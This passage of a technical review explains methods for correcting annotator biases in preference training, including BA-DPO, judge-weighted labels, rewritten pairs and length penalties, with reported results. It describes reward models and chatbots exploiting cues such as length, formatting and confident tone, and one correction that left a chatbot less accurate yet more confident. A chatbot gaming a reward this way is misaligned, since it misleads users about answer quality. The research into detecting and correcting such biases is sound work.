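Having many annotators with different tastes helps only partly. In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) assume that each annotator adds a personal bonus to every answer with some attribute, such as being long. They prove that if the annotators have enough comparisons in common, their votes determine how much these bonuses differ between annotators, but not how large the bonuses are overall.

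Suppose a short answer is worth 1 more than a long one. Ana gives long answers a bonus of 1.5 and Ben gives them 0.5, so the long answer leads by 0.5 for Ana and trails by 0.5 for Ben. Now suppose the short answer is worth only 0.5 more, Ana's bonus is 1 and Ben has no bias at all. The leads are the same, and therefore so are the predicted choices. The votes show that Ana favours length more than Ben does, but not whether Ben is unbiased.

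Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a more general result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They separate what a person wants from how the person turns wants into actions. Someone who always picks the longer answer may want long answers and choose well, want short answers and always choose the opposite, or want nothing in particular and pick the longer answer out of habit. All three explanations would fit perfectly even if researchers knew exactly what the person would do in every situation.

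It might seem that we could just pick the simplest explanation. But the person who gets everything backwards is about as simple to describe as the person who chooses well, because the description only needs two reversals, one of the wants and one of the way of choosing. A person who acts from habit and wants nothing is simpler still. The explanation most of us would find sensible, in which people have goals and a particular set of human weaknesses, is more complicated than that. (This part of the argument is less formal, because it measures simplicity by the length of a computer program and so depends on the programming language.)

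Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring what people want requires assumptions about their goals or about what counts as a mistake, and that these assumptions can't come from observation alone. People make such assumptions about each other all the time and often agree on them. Most would accept, for instance, that a confident tone shouldn't make a false statement count in an answer's favour. Every correction for a shared bias therefore relies on outside information of this kind. Even in a regression with style features, someone has to decide that the effect of length is a bias and should be subtracted.

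### Giving suspect labels less weight

If something other than the votes can identify biased choices, developers can make those choices count for less. Horter and colleagues use a language model as the judge. It estimates the probability *D* that a choice reflects a cognitive bias, and the label then gets the weight

$$\text{weight} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(\theta - D)}}$$

The threshold θ is the probability of bias at which a label has half its full weight, and *k* controls how sharply the weight falls around that point. With a threshold of 0.5 and a *k* of 10, a label with a 10% chance of being biased has a weight of 0.98, and one with a 90% chance has a weight of 0.02.

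The judge looks at the chosen answer as well as the question. Most people get questions like the Linda problem wrong, so a correct answer is an especially useful label and should keep its weight.

When most annotators choose the worse answer, giving labels different weights can correct the result, but changing every label's weight equally can't. Suppose three annotators pick the biased answer and one picks the sound one. With the weights above, the sound label has a weight of 0.98 and the other three have a total weight of 0.06. The reward model will score the sound answer higher as long as the sound label has more than three times the weight of each biased label.

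Horter and colleagues tested this on constructed data. They took about 29,000 test questions covering 29 cognitive biases, each with a sound answer and a biased one, and created three labels that favoured the biased answer for every label that favoured the sound one. A chatbot gave the sound answer 42.4% of the time before training, 67.6% after training with adjusted weights, and about 1.7% after training with fixed or random weights. When there were five biased labels for each sound one, the chatbot trained with adjusted weights still gave the sound answer 53.5% of the time.

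The results depended heavily on how well the judge recognised each bias. The adjustment raised the share of sound answers by more than 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four that it recognised less than 55% of the time. The researchers had also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find the types on which the judge's verdicts tended to be wrong, and then reversed those verdicts. They chose the threshold and *k* using questions whose answers they knew.

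These questions suited the method because each had an answer the researchers could treat as correct. For length, jargon and vague claims, a model judge may have a stronger form of the bias it is supposed to detect, as the models tested by Bharadwaj and colleagues did. A judge biased towards long answers could flag annotators who sensibly preferred a short one.

The results also don't show how much the original labels contributed. The comparison versions all used fixed or random weights, so a chatbot trained on the judge's verdicts alone might have done just as well.

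Overriding people's stated choices also risks paternalism, as Horter and colleagues acknowledge. They defend doing so where long-running psychological research shows that people choose less rationally. This is a good defence for errors of logic, but a weaker one when someone prefers a reassuring answer to a blunt one, since they may simply want reassurance.

### Estimating the bias during training

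Ferrara and colleagues' method, Bias-Adjusted Direct Preference Optimization, doesn't require a judge, but a developer must name the suspect attribute in advance. The method adds a term for each annotator's bias towards that attribute to the Bradley-Terry formula, much as arenas add a term for style. Training adjusts the chatbot and the bias terms together.

Training then changes the chatbot less when an annotator's choice fits their bias, and more when it goes against it. Suppose the chatbot currently treats a long and a short answer as equally good, and the annotator has a length bias of 1. If the annotator picks the long answer, the chatbot changes about half as much as in standard training. If they pick the short one, it changes about one and a half times as much. When both answers have the attribute, or neither does, training works as usual.

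The votes don't determine the overall level of bias, so developers have to set it another way. By default, the method is designed to keep the attribute about as common as it was in the chatbot's answers before preference training. Developers can instead set a target, such as using two kinds of name equally often, which Ferrara and colleagues call "a normative decision".

The first test of the method used deliberately planted biases. Each answer ended with a signature, and 60 simulated annotators favoured some kinds of name over others. The second test used MultiPref, a dataset with about 31,000 judgments from 227 real annotators. The attribute suspected of biasing these judgments was length, and an answer counted as long if it had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other. The table shows the results for a small and a larger chatbot when all annotators shared one bias term.

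| Measure | Chatbot | Before | Standard training | Adjusted training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names typical of women | Small | 50% | 96% | 55% |
| | Larger | 47% | 97% | 49% |
| Names typical of Black Americans | Small | 52% | 99% | 61% |
| | Larger | 52% | 99% | 56% |
| Average length in tokens | Small | 289 | 385 | 341 |
| | Larger | 310 | 378 | 344 |

Across all versions, the method removed 81–95% of the shift in names but only about half of the added length. The planted biases were an easier test, because the simulated annotators voted by the formula the method assumes. A name at the end of an answer also has nothing to do with its quality, whereas extra length sometimes does.

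Estimating a separate bias for each annotator hardly changed the trained chatbot, which receives no information about who cast each vote. Developers may therefore be able to correct a shared bias without knowing which annotator made which choice. The separate estimates did help predict how each simulated annotator would vote.

Nobody knows the right average length for the MultiPref answers, so Ferrara and colleagues used an indirect check. After standard training, the small chatbot's learned preferences predicted people's votes 13 percentage points better on pairs that differed in length than on other pairs, which suggests that it relied on length. The adjustment cut this gap to 2 points or less. For the larger chatbot, it cut the gap from about 9 points to between 3 and 5. But if people had good reasons to prefer some of the longer answers, a chatbot that learned those reasons would also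 appear biased on this check.

The default setting can also preserve an existing bias. Before preference training, the chatbots had already learned to imitate the answers that most annotators preferred. If those answers were too long, the default target, which is the chatbot's earlier length, is also too long. Biases that nobody specifies remain too. In the experiment with names, correcting for only one of the two attributes left the bias from the other in place and removed only part of the bias it targeted.

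### Holding the cue constant

Researchers can also train on the matched and rewritten pairs they use to measure a bias. Training only on matched pairs, such as answers of equal length, would discard a lot of data. Rewriting answers avoids this, but researchers must assume that the rewrite changes only the cue and that the cue deserves no credit.

Bharadwaj and colleagues used rewritten answers to correct reward models. They selected pairs in which neither answer had a particular cue, such as jargon, and had a language model add it to the rejected answer. They kept the original labels and trained the reward models further on a mix of these pairs and ordinary ones, so that the models would learn to prefer a plain answer to a worse one with jargon.

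The corrected models conflicted with the majority of human judges in 32.5% of cases, down from 39.4%. The conflict rate fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length. But it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The original reward models had favored lists about as much as people did and flattery slightly less, so the extra training overcorrected for both.

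The new pairs are likely to cause overcorrection. The added cue always appears in the losing answer, so the reward model learns to penalize the cue, when the aim was for it to ignore the cue. Adding the cue to the better answer equally often would be closer to that aim.

The human votes are also an imperfect standard for judging a reward model. If most people overrate lists, a reward model that overrates them just as much will appear well calibrated. Comparing a model with the votes can show whether it exaggerates people's biases, but not whether people's judgments are right.

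Removing differences in length can also remove something people want. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which balancing the lengths of chosen and rejected answers weakened the link between length and reward, but more than doubled the failure rate on questions where annotators favoured the longer answer. A reward model that had learned to ignore completeness along with length would poorly serve someone who asks for a full packing list for a mountain hike.

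### When a correction moves the problem elsewhere

Correcting a chatbot's reliance on one cue can make it rely more on another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small chatbot with a strong reward model and subtracted a penalty from the reward for every token in an answer. The table compares training without the penalty to training with the strongest penalty, each averaged over four runs.

| Measure | No penalty | Strong penalty |
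|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence on trivia | 80% | 84% |

The penalty shortened answers as intended, and a developer who checked only length and the multiple-choice score would have called it a success. But the chatbot got many more trivia questions wrong while becoming slightly more confident. Training without the penalty barely changed accuracy or confidence on the trivia questions, so the penalty caused the change.

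Lamparth and colleagues suggest that a length penalty discourages hedges because they add words, and that reward models already favour confident answers. They didn't directly test whether the reward for confidence drove the change. Most of the gap between confidence and accuracy came from the 15-point fall in accuracy, while confidence rose by only 4 points, so the evidence for the harm is stronger than the evidence for this explanation. The experiment also covered only one chatbot, one reward model and one set of training questions.

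Ferrara and colleagues saw a similar shift from length to formatting. A published length correction, used at its recommended strength, cut the small chatbot's answers to 138 tokens but raised the share with formatting such as headings and bold text from 62% under standard training to 70%.

A correction can fail even on the cue it targets. Lamparth and colleagues re-tested a method that estimates how reward rises with length across many questions and subtracts the trend. Averaged over five reward models, the method cut the correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04. But best-of-*n* sampling compares only answers to the same question, and among those answers the average strength of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. With one reward model, the accuracy of the selected answers to school maths problems fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

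Adding more questions to a fixed test set doesn't solve this problem. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a successful correction, a shift to another cue and an overcorrection can all produce the same results on such a test, even if the test includes the true quality of every answer. The outcome of a correction also depends on which answers the chatbot tends to write, and training changes those. Developers therefore have to use the corrected reward model to train a chatbot or select its answers, and then examine the results.

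### What tests with human data would need to show

To test the weighting method, researchers could mix questions with known answers into ordinary annotation work, then count how many real mistakes the judge flags and how many sound choices it would discard. The test should include errors hidden by a long answer or a confident tone, because a judge that recognises the Linda problem may still miss those. It should also include a chatbot trained only on the judge's verdicts, to show whether the human labels add anything.

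Estimating biases during training requires an independent measure of the shared bias. For length, the method's estimates on the MultiPref data were between 0.69 and 0.81, while counting every win by a longer answer as bias gives 0.99. Researchers could test how much of the preference for longer answers is bias by having the same annotators compare answers with padded versions that add no information. Ferrara and colleagues suggest using a few judgments from annotators known to be unbiased, but identifying them would require a similar test.

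When a correction relies on rewrites, people need to confirm that each rewrite kept the facts and added no useful information. The human votes used to judge whether a correction worked should come from annotators with enough time and knowledge to check the answers. Otherwise, a correction that removes a bias most people share will look like a failure.

With any of these methods, people should also judge the finished chatbot's answers, both to questions that need a long answer and to questions that don't. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a correction on at least two different starting chatbots and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy alongside correctness. They surveyed 30 published methods and found none with enough reported results to show that it had removed a bias without creating another. A method that passed such a test could still have shifted the chatbot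 towards a cue that nobody measured.
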